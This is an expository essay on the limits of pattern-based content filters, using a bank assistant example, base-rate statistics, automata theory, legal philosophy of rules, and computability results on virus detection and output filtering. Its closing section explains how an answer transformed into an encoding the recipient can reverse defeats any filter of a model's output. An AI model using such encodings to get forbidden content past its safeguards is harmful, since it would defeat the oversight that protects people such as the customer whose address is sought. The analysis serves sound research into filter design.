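Of the 2,078 messages the filter blocks, 80 are prohibited requests, so its precision is about 4 per cent. An employee checking the blocked messages would read about 26 for every prohibited request she found. If each message came from a different customer and the bank suspended all of their accounts, it would suspend about 25 innocent customers for every guilty one.

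In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of permitted requests that the filter blocks, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Before the filter runs, the odds that a message is prohibited are 1 to 999. The filter matches 80 per cent of prohibited messages and 2 per cent of permitted ones, so a match multiplies the odds by 40, to about 1 to 25. A match is strong evidence that a message is prohibited, but prohibited messages are so rare that most matched messages are permitted.

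Higher recall would barely improve precision, which depends much more on the false-alarm rate. A filter that caught all 100 prohibited requests, with the same 2 per cent false-alarm rate, would have a precision of 4.8 per cent.

| Permitted requests blocked | False alarms | Precision at 80% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.5% | about 500 | 14% |
| 0.08% | about 80 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 89% |

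The filter can block no more than about one permitted message in 1,250 if half of its refusals are to be correct. A long list makes that hard because its entries' false alarms add up. If each of 200 entries blocks one permitted message in 10,000, and they rarely block the same message, the list blocks about 2 per cent of permitted messages.

The bank's later entries also tend to be less precise than its early ones. An entry that blocks ten permitted messages and catches ten prohibited requests has a precision of 50 per cent. An entry for a rare wording that also blocks ten permitted messages but catches only one prohibited request has a precision of 9 per cent. If people learn to avoid all the listed wordings and the bank's recall falls from 80 to 20 per cent, its overall precision drops to 1 per cent.

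### Measured false-alarm rates

Two per cent is a realistic false-alarm rate for a simple filter in ordinary use. In *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of chatbots that have to keep a password secret, a substring check on incoming prompts raised the false-alarm rate for ordinary users by about two percentage points. Trained models make such errors too. Those in *PGuard* (2026) intercepted an average of 3.7 to 5.1 per cent of benign text queries.

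False positive rates can be far higher on text about the forbidden subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms to screen a language model's training documents for knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. The list flagged documents that contained two or more of its terms, which included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", both common in harmless research.

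On a test set made up largely of biology papers and texts adapted from them, the list caught 98 per cent of the documents it was meant to catch, with a precision of 58 per cent. Given the size of the test set, it must have flagged about 53 per cent of the harmless documents. On the web pages used for most of the training, it flagged only 8.4 per cent of all documents, so its false-alarm rate there was at most 8.4 per cent. Quoting only one of these rates can make the list seem to block far too much or fairly little harmless text.

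The list's precision in a second test was misleadingly low, at 44 per cent, because the researchers had added about 6,600 harmless web pages from a collection that the blocklist had already flagged. Every one of those pages was bound to count as a false alarm. The researchers had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, which is easier to justify for training data than for a chatbot because discarding a harmless document doesn't leave a user without an answer.

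The email guardrail that Grynets and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 4 of 13 clean drafts, or 31 per cent. With so few drafts, the true rate for text of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 61 per cent.

### Who gets the false alarms

An average rate doesn't show how unevenly false alarms are spread among customers. If they were random, a 2 per cent rate would give a customer who sent 20 messages a one-in-three chance of at least one wrongful refusal. But most customers may never have a message blocked, while someone from Scunthorpe is blocked every time he types his address.

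In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined what a blocklist had removed from C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers and others used to train language models. C4's creators had discarded every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A false alarm in autocomplete removes one suggestion, but in C4 it removed a whole page.

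The researchers rebuilt the collection without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The blocklist had reduced the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of about 8 per cent, but it had removed 21 per cent of the text. The discarded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, probably in part because a single listed word was enough to remove a page and longer pages have more chances to contain one.

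Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The results don't show how many removals were mistakes, because the list was also supposed to remove hateful and otherwise offensive text, and the researchers sorted pages by topic without judging each one.

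They then looked for mentions of 22 identities, such as religions, races and sexual orientations. For each, they calculated the pointwise mutual information between the mention and removal:

$$\mathrm{PMI} = \log \frac{P(\text{mentioned and removed})}{P(\text{mentioned})\,P(\text{removed})}$$

The result is zero if pages that mention the identity are removed at the average rate, and positive if they are removed more often. Words for sexual orientations, including "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", had the highest values. In a small sample of the removed pages, the researchers found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" contained none of the offensive or sexual material that the list was meant to remove. Several of these pages discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

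Finally, Dodge and colleagues compared pages by dialect. They estimated which variety of English each page was written in, using a statistical model trained on US census data and 60 million tweets with known locations.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The blocklist removed pages in African American English almost seven times as often as pages in White-aligned English. Nobody checked how many pages in each group were really offensive, so the false-alarm rates are unknown. The model that classified the pages by dialect was trained on tweets, so it may have misclassified some longer web pages. One likely cause of the gap is that the same word can be an insult in one community and a friendly form of address in another. Dodge and colleagues point to a reclaimed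 slur on the list that people find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it.

After filtering, only 0.07 per cent of the pages in C4 were in African American English. The blocklist explains a small part of this, because if it removed 42 per cent of such pages, they already made up only about 0.1 per cent of the collection before it ran.

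## Why no fixed template is free of error

Carelessness explains many filtering errors. AOL could have avoided blocking the people of Scunthorpe by matching whole words, and C4's creators could have looked at more than one word before they discarded a page. But for most policies, even a patient author cannot write a list that makes no errors. If people can phrase their requests as they like, and if meaning or circumstances determine which requests are prohibited, no fixed set of patterns of workable size can sort the requests without error.

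A set of patterns is fixed if somebody wrote it before the requests arrived and it doesn't change as they come in. Its size is workable if the bank can write, check and store it. Without these conditions, or with a policy that concerns only wording, a perfect filter can exist in theory.

### One text, two right answers

The bank's employees use the assistant too. One customer, Anna Berg, is a landlord with several hundred accounts, and in a year employees type "Where does Anna Berg live?" 1,000 times. In 970 cases the employee needs the address for work, and the policy permits the request. The other 30 requests come from employees with no right to know, such as one whose cousin is in a rent dispute with Berg.

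A filter that receives only the text must treat all 1,000 messages alike. It makes 30 misses if it lets them through and 970 false alarms if it blocks them, so 30 errors is the minimum.

The same reasoning gives a minimum for all requests together. Let $P(x)$ be the share of requests that consist of the text $x$, and $p(x)$ the chance that a request with this text is prohibited. Letting $x$ through is wrong with probability $p(x)$, and blocking it is wrong with probability $1-p(x)$. The best filter picks whichever is smaller, and it can choose separately for every text, so the least possible share of wrong decisions is

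$$E_{\min} = \sum_x P(x)\,\min\bigl(p(x),\,1-p(x)\bigr)$$

Statisticians call this the Bayes error rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that employees send 10,000 requests a year, each with one of only three wordings.

| Text | Requests | Prohibited | Better decision | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where does Anna Berg live?" | 1,000 | 30 | let through | 30 |
| "List all customers in Mill Lane" | 200 | 150 | block | 50 |
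| "When does the branch close?" | 8,800 | 0 | let through | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 180 | | 80 |

Even the ideal filter makes at least 80 errors in 10,000 requests, or 0.8 per cent, with a recall of only 83 per cent and a precision of 75 per cent. Deciding at random doesn't help. If the filter tossed a coin whenever someone asked about Anna Berg, it would make about 500 errors on that text instead of 30.

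If the bank considers misses worse than false alarms, it should block a text when $p(x)$ times the harm of a miss exceeds $1-p(x)$ times the harm of a false alarm. For the question about Anna Berg, it should block if a miss is more than about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. Blocking would prevent all misses on that text, but it would also refuse 970 employees who were doing their jobs.

The derivation doesn't depend on patterns, so a trained model or a human reader who received only the text would face the same minimum number of errors. Only information beyond the text can lower it. Suppose the bank also checks whether the employee has Anna Berg's file open. In 960 cases the file is open, and five of those requests are prohibited. In the other 40 cases it is closed, and 25 are prohibited. If the bank lets the 960 through and blocks the 40, it makes 5 misses and 15 false alarms, so the minimum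 drops from 30 errors to 20.

A fixed filter can also make more errors than the minimum because $p(x)$ changes. If a newspaper reports that Anna Berg has won the lottery, 60 of the next 100 employees who ask where she lives may be merely curious. Blocking the question would then cause 40 errors, but a filter written the year before would still allow it and make 60.

These errors are hard to find in a test. If no text occurs twice in the bank's log, each text is recorded only once, as either prohibited or permitted. Every estimate of $p(x)$ is then 0 or 1, so the estimated minimum error is zero. A table of those exact messages would sort the old log perfectly but be no use for next week's messages. The true minimum depends on how often people with different rights would send the same words, which the log doesn't show.

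A pattern filter can also fail to distinguish different texts, because it reduces each message to a set of yes-or-no results, one per pattern. Ten patterns allow at most 1,024 combinations of results, so every possible text falls into one of at most 1,024 groups. If the only pattern is the phrase "home address", then "Where does Maria Keller live?" and "What is my balance?" belong to the same group because neither contains it, and the filter must treat them alike. The minimum-error formula applies to groups as it does to texts, and the resulting minimum is the same or higher. Adding patterns can separate different texts within a group, but not identical texts, which always produce the same results.

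### Comparing two names

The bank could try to add the missing circumstance to the text by having a program on its customer channel write the logged-in customer's name in front of each request. In shortened form, Anna Berg's request for her own address becomes "anna berg#anna berg", and Maria Keller's request for Anna Berg's address becomes "maria keller#anna berg". The two requests no longer produce the same text, and the policy is now a simple rule about the string, which permits a request if the names on both sides of the # are identical.

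Ordinary regular expressions still can't apply this rule to names of unlimited length. An automaton with a fixed number of states, like the one Aho and Corasick built for keywords, can implement any such expression. A single automaton can also implement a whole list of them, by treating each combination of the separate automata's states as one of its own states.

If a machine has ten states and a bank has eleven customers, at least two customers' names must leave the machine in the same state after it reads the name and the sign "#". Say these names are "anna berg" and "maria keller". What the machine does next depends only on its state and the remaining letters, so if the rest of the text is "anna berg", it gives the same answer whichever of the two is logged in. The policy permits one request and prohibits the other, so the machine gets one of them wrong.

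Adding states only postpones the problem. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that a finite automaton can sort the texts correctly if and only if their beginnings fall into a finite number of equivalence classes, and that the smallest such automaton has exactly one state per class (the Myhill–Nerode theorem). Two beginnings are equivalent if every ending makes both complete texts permitted or both prohibited.

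For two different names $u$ and $v$, the beginnings "$u$#" and "$v$#" are never equivalent, because adding $u$ to the first gives "$u$#$u$", which is permitted, and adding it to the second gives "$v$#$u$", which is prohibited. Each possible name therefore needs its own class. If names can have any length, there are infinitely many classes, and no finite automaton has enough states.

Here a name is any string of exactly $n$ letters from a to z. Limiting the length makes the number of possible names finite, but that number grows quickly as $n$ increases.

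| Letters in the name | States needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 3 | 17,576 |
| 5 | about 11.9 million |
| 10 | about 141 trillion |

The bank has a finite number of customers, so it doesn't need to allow for every possible string. It could write an entry for each of a million customers, such as "anna berg#anna berg", and check them all in one pass. But it would have to add an entry whenever somebody opened an account or changed their name, so the list would be a copy of the customer database and no longer fixed.

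The theorem also doesn't cover every tool that programmers call a regular expression. Many programming languages add back-references, which stand for text matched earlier in the pattern. In `^([a-z ]+)#\1$`, the part in round brackets matches the first name, `\1` requires the same name again after the `#`, and `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the text. The program stores the first name and checks the second against it, so this pattern can compare names of any length, which no finite automaton can do. Some libraries omit back-references because they can make matching very slow.

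A pattern with back-references can test whether two names are the same, but the bank's policy is about whether they belong to the same person.

| Logged-in customer | Whose address the message asks for | Same letters | Same person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | "Anna Berg" | yes | yes | correctly passed |
| Anna Berg | "Annie Berg", her nickname | no | yes | false alarm |
| Anna Berg | "Anna Berg", another customer | yes | no | miss |
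| Anna Berg | "the chair of the tennis club" | no | depends on the date | sometimes a false alarm |

The bank could add a table of nicknames, but "Annie" can be short for Anna, Anne or Annabel, and the bank may have an Anne Berg as well. Descriptions are harder to handle because the person they refer to can change. If Anna Berg chairs the tennis club in June and Maria Keller takes over in July, the same customer can send the same words in both months, and the policy permits only the June request. Putting the name in front of the message removed one collision, but it doesn't remove this one, because the result of the club's election isn't in the text either.

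### What happens when a pattern gets wider

An author who finds that a filter misses too many prohibited requests can widen its patterns to match more texts. The table continues the example in which the phrase "home address" caught 60 of 100 prohibited requests and blocked 240 of 9,900 permitted ones. All the figures are invented.

| The filter blocks any message with | Prohibited requests caught | Permitted requests blocked |
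|---|---|---|
| "home address of [name]" | 35 | 12 |
| "home address" | 60 | 240 |
| "address" | 78 | 610 |
| "address" or "live" | 91 | 890 |
| "address", "live" or any person's name | 98 | 3,400 |
| anything at all | 100 | 9,900 |

Each row matches everything that the row above it matches, so neither number can fall as the pattern widens. A perfect filter would have 100 in the middle column and 0 in the last. To get there by widening the pattern, the bank would have to match every prohibited wording before it matched any permitted one.

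If the policy lets customers report suspicious requests, no list of substring patterns can catch even one prohibited request without also blocking permitted ones that somebody could send. A pattern that catches a prohibited request $x$ also matches every longer text that contains $x$, including a customer's report that quotes $x$ word for word.

The bank can avoid these false alarms by requiring the pattern to match the whole message. But then the pattern misses a request that begins with a greeting. If the bank adds common greetings to the pattern, it will still miss a request that begins with a story about a parcel. If the bank adds a slot at the start that accepts any text, the slot also accepts "A stranger has just asked me", and the customer's report is blocked again.

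This last part of the argument is an observation about how people use language, not a theorem. A pattern can match an unlimited number of texts without error if its open slot allows only harmless variation, such as any number of repetitions of the word "please". Errors arise when the slot is wide enough to hold the stories and explanations people put around a request, because some of those explanations change what the request is.

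Exceptions are also patterns, so they can let through messages their author meant to block. The bank might block "address" except in messages that contain "my address", which would help customers who want to update their details. But it would also let through "My address book has no entry for Maria Keller. Where does she live?"

### Where a pattern filter can be perfect

The proofs don't rule out error-free filters, and some are useful. The simplest case is a policy about the wording itself, such as a ban on printing a competitor's name. Every $p(x)$ is then 0 or 1, so the minimum error is zero, and a one-line pattern achieves it.

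The operator has to mean the rule literally, though. If the operator objects when a misspelling of the name gets through, the policy was meant to cover what a request means and not only its exact spelling.

A closed menu can also be free of error, because people can't phrase requests in their own words. If a bank offers its customers thirty buttons and no text box, its employees can check all thirty and remove any that the policy forbids.

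Glukhov and colleagues describe a looser version, which they call prompt templates. Their example is an email assistant that accepts only a prepared set of requests, such as finding all emails on a given topic from a given sender. The designer can check every template in advance because there are relatively few. If the model is also deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input, the designer could replace it with a table of prepared answers.

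One of this design's templates asks for the contact information of a named person or company. Whether a bank should allow that request depends on the name in the slot and on who is asking. A "Show my home address" button avoids this problem because the bank's program fills in the customer from the login. Also, if people still type freely and a language model picks the template that fits best, the model can pick the wrong one, even if the templates themselves are free of error.

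Checking each menu item separately may not be enough either, since several harmless answers can combine into a prohibited one. Glukhov and colleagues note that a provider could check every combination of inputs and outputs up to some length, but that this might take unreasonable effort. A menu of 50 items allows 312.5 million sequences of five requests.

The third case is text of limited length. If messages can't exceed a certain length, their number is finite, and somebody could in theory write a table that lists the correct decision for each. The table would be perfect as long as no decision depended on circumstances outside the message. But the number of possible messages rises steeply with the length allowed. The figures below assume a vocabulary of 10,000 words and an employee who judges one message per second without a break.

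| Words in the message | Possible messages | Time to judge them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^4$ | under three hours |
| 2 | $10^8$ | about three years |
| 3 | $10^{12}$ | about 32,000 years |
| 20 | $10^{80}$ | about $3 \times 10^{72}$ years |

Most strings of 20 random words are nonsense, but even if only one in $10^{40}$ made sense, the table would still need a judgment for each of $10^{40}$ messages.

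A list of patterns compresses such a table, but for an arbitrary policy, a good enough compression almost certainly doesn't exist. There are $2^{10^{80}}$ ways to divide the 20-word messages into permitted and prohibited ones, while a list and program that together fill one gigabyte can take at most $2^{8 \times 10^9}$ forms. Filters of that size can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the possible divisions.

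But a real policy isn't an arbitrary division. Employees can learn the bank's rule about addresses in a few minutes and apply it to sentences they have never read, so it must have a fairly compact description. They haven't learned a list of letter sequences, though. The counting argument doesn't exclude a compact program that sorts texts by meaning, and limits on all algorithms, such as Rice's theorem, need separate proofs.

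### No vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued for decades about how far a rule's wording can settle its application. Their standard example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park, from Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether the rule covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

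Hart meant his example of a rule against vehicles in the park to defend rules. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that he was answering the legal realists. He thought they had concentrated on difficult appeal cases and so underestimated how often a rule has a plain answer.

The bank's policy also has a penumbra of unclear cases. Suppose Anna Berg lives above her office and somebody asks for the office's address. If four of ten employees who read the policy consider the request prohibited and six consider it permitted, any decision contradicts at least four of them. The minimum-error formula covers this case with $p(x) = 0.4$, except that $p(x)$ now measures disagreement about the policy instead of differences between the people asking. According to *No Vehicles In The Park*, a forum post by vincebowdren (2024), David Turner made a small online game out of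 the park rule to show how hard it is to agree on policies for content moderation, spam and fraud.

An author can settle the doubts she foresees. For example, the bank could define a home address as the address of any building where the person sleeps, which would cover the office. Schauer distinguishes this ordinary vagueness from open texture, a term the philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced for the possibility that even a precise word becomes doubtful when something unexpected happens. Schauer borrows an example from J. L. Austin, who imagined a bird that met every known criterion for a goldfinch and then exploded.

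In *The Dynamics of Open Texture*, Kendrick (2023) calls a word open-textured if, for some object, neither the way people use the word nor any other fact settles whether the word applies. Hart's "vehicle" is a classic case under that definition, but Schauer would call the doubt about whether roller skates are vehicles vagueness rather than open texture.

Someone who writes filters can test her patterns on vague cases because she can think of them in advance. But a bank that defined "home address" in 1990 as a street, a house number and a town had no reason to consider a live location sent from a phone. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) quotes Waismann as limiting this weakness to "most, though not all" empirical concepts. An account number with exactly eight digits is plausibly an exception.

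The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller objected to Hart with a case in which the word "vehicle" is clear but the result still seems wrong. Some patriots want to put a fully working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller argued that nobody could decide whether the rule against vehicles in the park covered the truck without asking what the rule was for. Schauer thinks this example is slightly flawed, since one might say that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle.

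He prefers another of Fuller's cases, a railway station with a rule against sleeping. The rule is meant to stop people from living in the station, but a passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train also breaks it. The word "sleeping" clearly applies to him, so vagueness doesn't explain the error. The rule also fails in the other direction, because somebody who moves into the waiting room but stays awake all night doesn't break it.

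Legal theorists call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose doesn't (a false alarm), and under-inclusive if it omits cases that its purpose does cover (a miss). Courts sometimes accept such errors. Schauer cites a 1985 decision in which the US Supreme Court enforced a deadline of "prior to December 31" as written, despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the last day of the year.

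A pattern filter is even more literal than that court. The judges applied the meaning of the words and refused only to look behind it, whereas a filter compares letters. If the park rule were a blocklist with the single entry "vehicle", it would let through "May I drive my car to the pond?" and block "Are vehicles allowed?" Yet a car falls within the core of Hart's rule, which he thought needed no further discussion. The bank's filter can therefore fail because the policy's wording doesn't match its purpose or because the patterns don't match that wording. Legal philosophy is mostly about the first problem, but the second can make a filter fail even on cases lawyers would find easy.

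### When a rule is worth its errors

The park doesn't have to take down its sign because of these errors. DeCew's review of Schauer's book on rules reports Schauer's view that a rule isn't defective merely because it is over- or under-inclusive. One example is a ban on alcohol for people under 21, which is under-inclusive because some older people can't drink responsibly either. When such a case comes up, the question is whether to keep or revise the rule, and there can be good reasons to keep it.

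Schauer gives one of those reasons in his article on the park. We may have to accept a bad result in order to stop judges, officials or police officers from changing a rule whenever they think they know better, since they may be wrong. He criticises Hart for suggesting in a later book that legal rules must always remain open to new exceptions. Some legal systems work that way, but others keep to the wording and leave any change to the legislature.

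A bank could make a similar case for its blocklist. The list doesn't depend on how an employee feels about a customer, it gives the same answer every day, and an auditor can read all of it. These advantages matter if the alternative is a decision-maker the bank doesn't trust, but they matter less if the alternative makes far fewer mistakes. Schauer's argument doesn't establish how many mistakes are too many.

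*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of rules and standards. Kaplow defines a rule as a law that gets its content before people act, like a numerical speed limit, and a standard as one that gets its content afterwards, from whoever judges the case. Montana's law requiring drivers to keep to a reasonable and prudent speed, which a court struck down in 1998, was a standard. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply, so a rule becomes more attractive the more often people have to apply it.

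The bank can do this calculation for its own list. Suppose the list costs €2,000 to write and almost nothing to run. Suppose also that an employee who judges messages by hand, and can check who is asking, costs €0.50 per message and makes no mistakes. The filter makes 40 misses and 240 false alarms per 10,000 messages. If a miss costs the bank €50 and a false alarm €1, the errors cost €2,240 per 10,000 messages, or about €0.22 per message. The list is then about €0.28 cheaper per message than the employee and pays for itself after about 7,250 messages.

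If a miss costs €500, because a stalker may find his victim, the list's errors cost about €2 per message, four times as much as the employee. The list then never pays for itself, however many messages arrive. With these figures, it can pay for itself only if a miss costs less than about €119.

This comparison changes two things at once. It replaces a short list with a careful reader, and a decision made in advance with one made on the spot. Kaplow warns against confusing the two changes, since how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate questions. It is therefore unfair to blame rules in general for the errors of a crude one. A longer, better list might halve the bank's errors and make the rule worth having again. The collision argument shows only that more detail can't eliminate those errors entirely.

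Another advantage of rules that Kaplow identifies is that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to their plans. Schauer describes a family in a pickup truck who arrive at the park for a picnic, see the sign and turn round without any official having to act. This advantage applies poorly to blocklists, because the bank's customers can't read its list before they type and learn about an entry only when it blocks them. If the bank published the list, honest customers could avoid the words that cause false alarms, but the stranger who wants Maria Keller's address could avoid them too.

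## What computability and cryptography prove about every filter

The proof about comparing two names applies only to machines with a fixed number of states. A bank could avoid that limit by replacing its patterns with an ordinary program, which can store names, look up records and compare them. But other limits apply to every program, including the largest language model. An early limit on security filters comes from research on computer viruses in the 1980s.

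### A virus that runs its own detector

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, counts a program as a virus if it can infect others, which means changing them so that they contain a copy of it, whether exact or altered. The definition doesn't require damage. One of his examples compresses other programs to save disk space and asks the user's permission first, but it is still a virus because it spreads.

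Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) proves that no detector can always tell correctly from a program's text whether the program is a virus. If such a detector, D, existed, someone could use it to write a program, the "contradictory virus", that runs D on its own text and then does the opposite of what D reports. D would therefore be wrong about that program.

| D's report on the program | What the program does next | Correct report |
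|---|---|---|
| virus | infects nothing | not a virus |
| not a virus | infects another program | virus |

The proof assumes that the program can contain a copy of D. It holds even if an attacker can't get D's code in practice, because D is supposed to be right about every possible program, including those nobody is able to write. The proof doesn't depend on how D works, so it applies to a list of patterns as well as a trained classifier.

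Cohen used the same argument against a program meant to decide whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. Each variant runs the program on the pair. If the program reports that they are equivalent, they do different things, and if it reports a difference, they do the same thing.

He wrote that any particular virus can still be caught by some scheme, but that every scheme will miss some virus. His sample virus, for example, writes 1234567 in the first line of every file it infects, so a detector can catch it by searching for that line. He suggested looking for suspicious activity that a program can easily identify, and accepting some misses and false alarms. The bank did much the same when it used the phrase "home address" in place of its policy.

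Every detector that always gives an answer must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only a thousand, somebody could add a table of the right answers for those thousand and have a perfect detector. But infinitely many errors can still be a tiny share of all programs. Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector could be right nearly all of the time. A detector could also avoid all misses by calling every program a virus, or avoid all false alarms by calling none a virus.

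Cohen extended his claim to detectors that watch what a program does. Under his definition, a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, is a virus if it compiles a new version of itself. It does this only when it receives particular inputs, so to predict whether it will spread, a detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance, which brings back the original problem.

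Evans, however, sees no theoretical reason why a system that monitors behaviour couldn't be perfect, provided someone can define malicious behaviour precisely. This is compatible with Cohen's claim because Cohen's detector has to predict whether a program will ever infect a file, whereas a monitor only has to stop the program when it tries.

### Requests that contain programs

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a similar limit for almost every question about a program's behaviour, not just whether it spreads.

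Suppose the bank lets customers paste in short scripts, which the assistant runs on their transactions. The policy prohibits any script that prints another customer's address. Consider a script that runs some program $A$, discards $A$'s output, and then prints Maria Keller's address. If $A$ eventually stops, the script prints the address and is prohibited. If $A$ runs forever, the script never prints the address and is allowed. A filter that judged all such scripts correctly would therefore determine, for every $A$, whether $A$ stops.

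Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this. His proof also uses a program that runs the supposed test on itself and does the opposite of what the test predicts. Cohen adapted that program for his virus.

Evans proves the result about viruses in this way too, with "infect a file" as the last step. He first redirects everything that $A$ writes to a temporary copy of the file system, so that $A$ can't infect anything itself. (The final formula in his essay has a stray "not", which reverses the answer.)

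Suppose, for example, that $A$ searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. It stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to prove that conjecture since 1742. A filter would have to settle the conjecture to judge the script correctly. But the bank would block the script anyway, because no honest customer needs one that ends with an instruction to print Maria Keller's address. If the conjecture is true, the refusal is technically a false alarm, but it does the bank no harm. Some errors therefore don't matter, even where a filter can't avoid making them.

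Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to requests in general. They represent a program as a Turing machine $M$, Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory, and its behaviour as $L(M)$, the set of inputs that it accepts. Let $\mathbb{P}$ be the set of behaviours that the provider permits, and $\langle M\rangle$ the text that describes $M$. The programs that a filter should let through are then

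$$P_{TM} = \{\langle M\rangle \mid L(M) \in \mathbb{P}\}$$

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the provider permits its behaviour, unless the provider permits all behaviours or none. Some requests consist of a program, so no filter can judge every request correctly either.

Rice's theorem applies to every filter, but only for policies about what a program does. It doesn't apply to a ban on scripts that contain the word "address", or to a service that accepts no programs. The question "Where does Maria Keller live?" may be hard for a filter, but not because of computability.

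Excluding programs from a chatbot is harder than it sounds, though. Glukhov and colleagues also count step-by-step instructions in ordinary language as programs, since a language model can carry those out too.

### One virus that every detector gets wrong

Cohen's proof shows that every detector fails on some virus, but it might be a different virus for each detector. He thought that every infection could be detected by some detector. In 2000 David Chess and Steve White described a virus for which no error-free detector exists.

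3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a blog post by Juan Tapiador, presents the two proofs together. Chess and White treat a virus as a set of programs that can produce one another, directly or through several generations. Each program in their virus runs a subroutine on its own text. The program stops if the subroutine returns "true", but if it returns "false", the program replaces the subroutine with a random program and spreads. In the simplest program in the set, the subroutine always returns "false".

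The random replacement can be any program, including any detector for this virus. If the detector reports that the resulting program belongs to the virus, the program stops without spreading, so it doesn't belong. If the detector clears it, the program spreads and does belong.

Cohen's remark still holds for a virus that never changes, because a detector can search for its exact text. Chess and White's virus has infinitely many forms, but a single pattern can catch them all if false alarms are acceptable, because the code around the subroutine stays the same. The pattern also matches programs that contain that code but never spread.

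Chess and White claimed little practical impact for the result beyond dispelling the idea that anyone with a copy of a virus can always make a detector for it that produces no false positives.

### Real inputs are bounded

These theorems assume unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Glukhov and colleagues concede that Rice's theorem therefore "does not technically apply" to the systems people use.

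A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states. If a program runs for more steps than there are states, the computer must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same steps forever. Running a program for that many steps therefore shows whether it stops. Evans considers a very simple computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which has $2^{131072}$ possible states, a number with 39,457 digits. His essay wrongly gives it 81 digits, but he is right that nobody could carry out the test.

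A perfect filter, like the table of every possible short message, is possible in theory but would require too many computing resources. Spinellis (2002) argues that for viruses of bounded length, probably no method is both always reliable and quicker than running the program to the end.

His proof uses the satisfiability problem. A formula combines several true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether any combination of values makes the formula true. Checking one combination is easy, but $N$ variables have $2^N$ combinations. With 60 variables, a computer that checked a billion combinations per second could need more than 36 years.

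Satisfiability is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A quick method for any NP-complete problem would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but no one has proved it.

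Spinellis builds a virus that tries every combination of values for a formula's variables as it reproduces. Each copy contains the formula, a counter and a flag. The copy reads the counter's binary digits as values for the variables, permanently sets the flag to "true" if they make the formula true, and passes on the flag and a counter increased by one. His example formula is "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and not $x_0$".

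| Counter | $x_1$ | $x_0$ | Formula | Flag in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | false | false |
| 1 | no | yes | false | false |
| 2 | yes | no | true | true |
| 3 | yes | yes | false | true |

The fourth copy has the counter at 4 and the flag set to "true", while the original had the counter at 0 and the flag set to "false". The fourth copy descends from the original exactly when some combination of truth values makes the formula true. A detector that could decide quickly and reliably whether the copy descends from the original would therefore solve satisfiability quickly.

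This result applies to every filter that has to work quickly, provided the common belief about NP is correct. But it concerns the hardest cases of a general problem. An antivirus company could work out the answer for one particular formula and store it, so the difficulty arises only for a detector that has to handle any formula it receives.

Spinellis also describes a detector that would probably be good enough. It flags every program that contains the virus's formula, whatever the counter and the flag contain, and its running time is proportional to the program's length. It would wrongly flag only programs that look exactly like a copy of the virus but couldn't have descended from it, and hardly any innocent programs would look like that.

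### Answers in code

Glukhov and colleagues also respond to the objection about bounded inputs with a theorem about a filter that judges a model's answers. If the bank forbids the assistant to reveal Maria Keller's address in English, it surely also forbids revealing it in German to somebody who reads German. They generalise this premise to every reversible transformation. If a text is impermissible, so is any transformed version that the recipient knows how to undo.

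The theorem assumes that the model can apply any transformation the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the user can undo. Let $\Sigma^n$ be the set of all strings of at most $n$ tokens, and $P$ the set of permissible ones. Then

$$P \in \{\varnothing,\ \Sigma^n\}$$

so either nothing is permissible or everything is.

For the proof, suppose one text is permissible, such as "The branch closes at five", and another is not, such as "Maria Keller lives at 12 Mill Lane". A transformation that swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged is reversible. If the model answers "The branch closes at five", that answer may be the address after the swap, and a recipient who knows the swap can recover the address. The sentence about the branch is therefore impermissible, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning works for any other pair.

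The proof holds however much computing power the filter has, so it applies to any filter or human reader that receives only the answer. As with the employees who asked where Anna Berg lives, the decision depends on a fact that isn't in the text. Here, that fact is what the recipient can decode.

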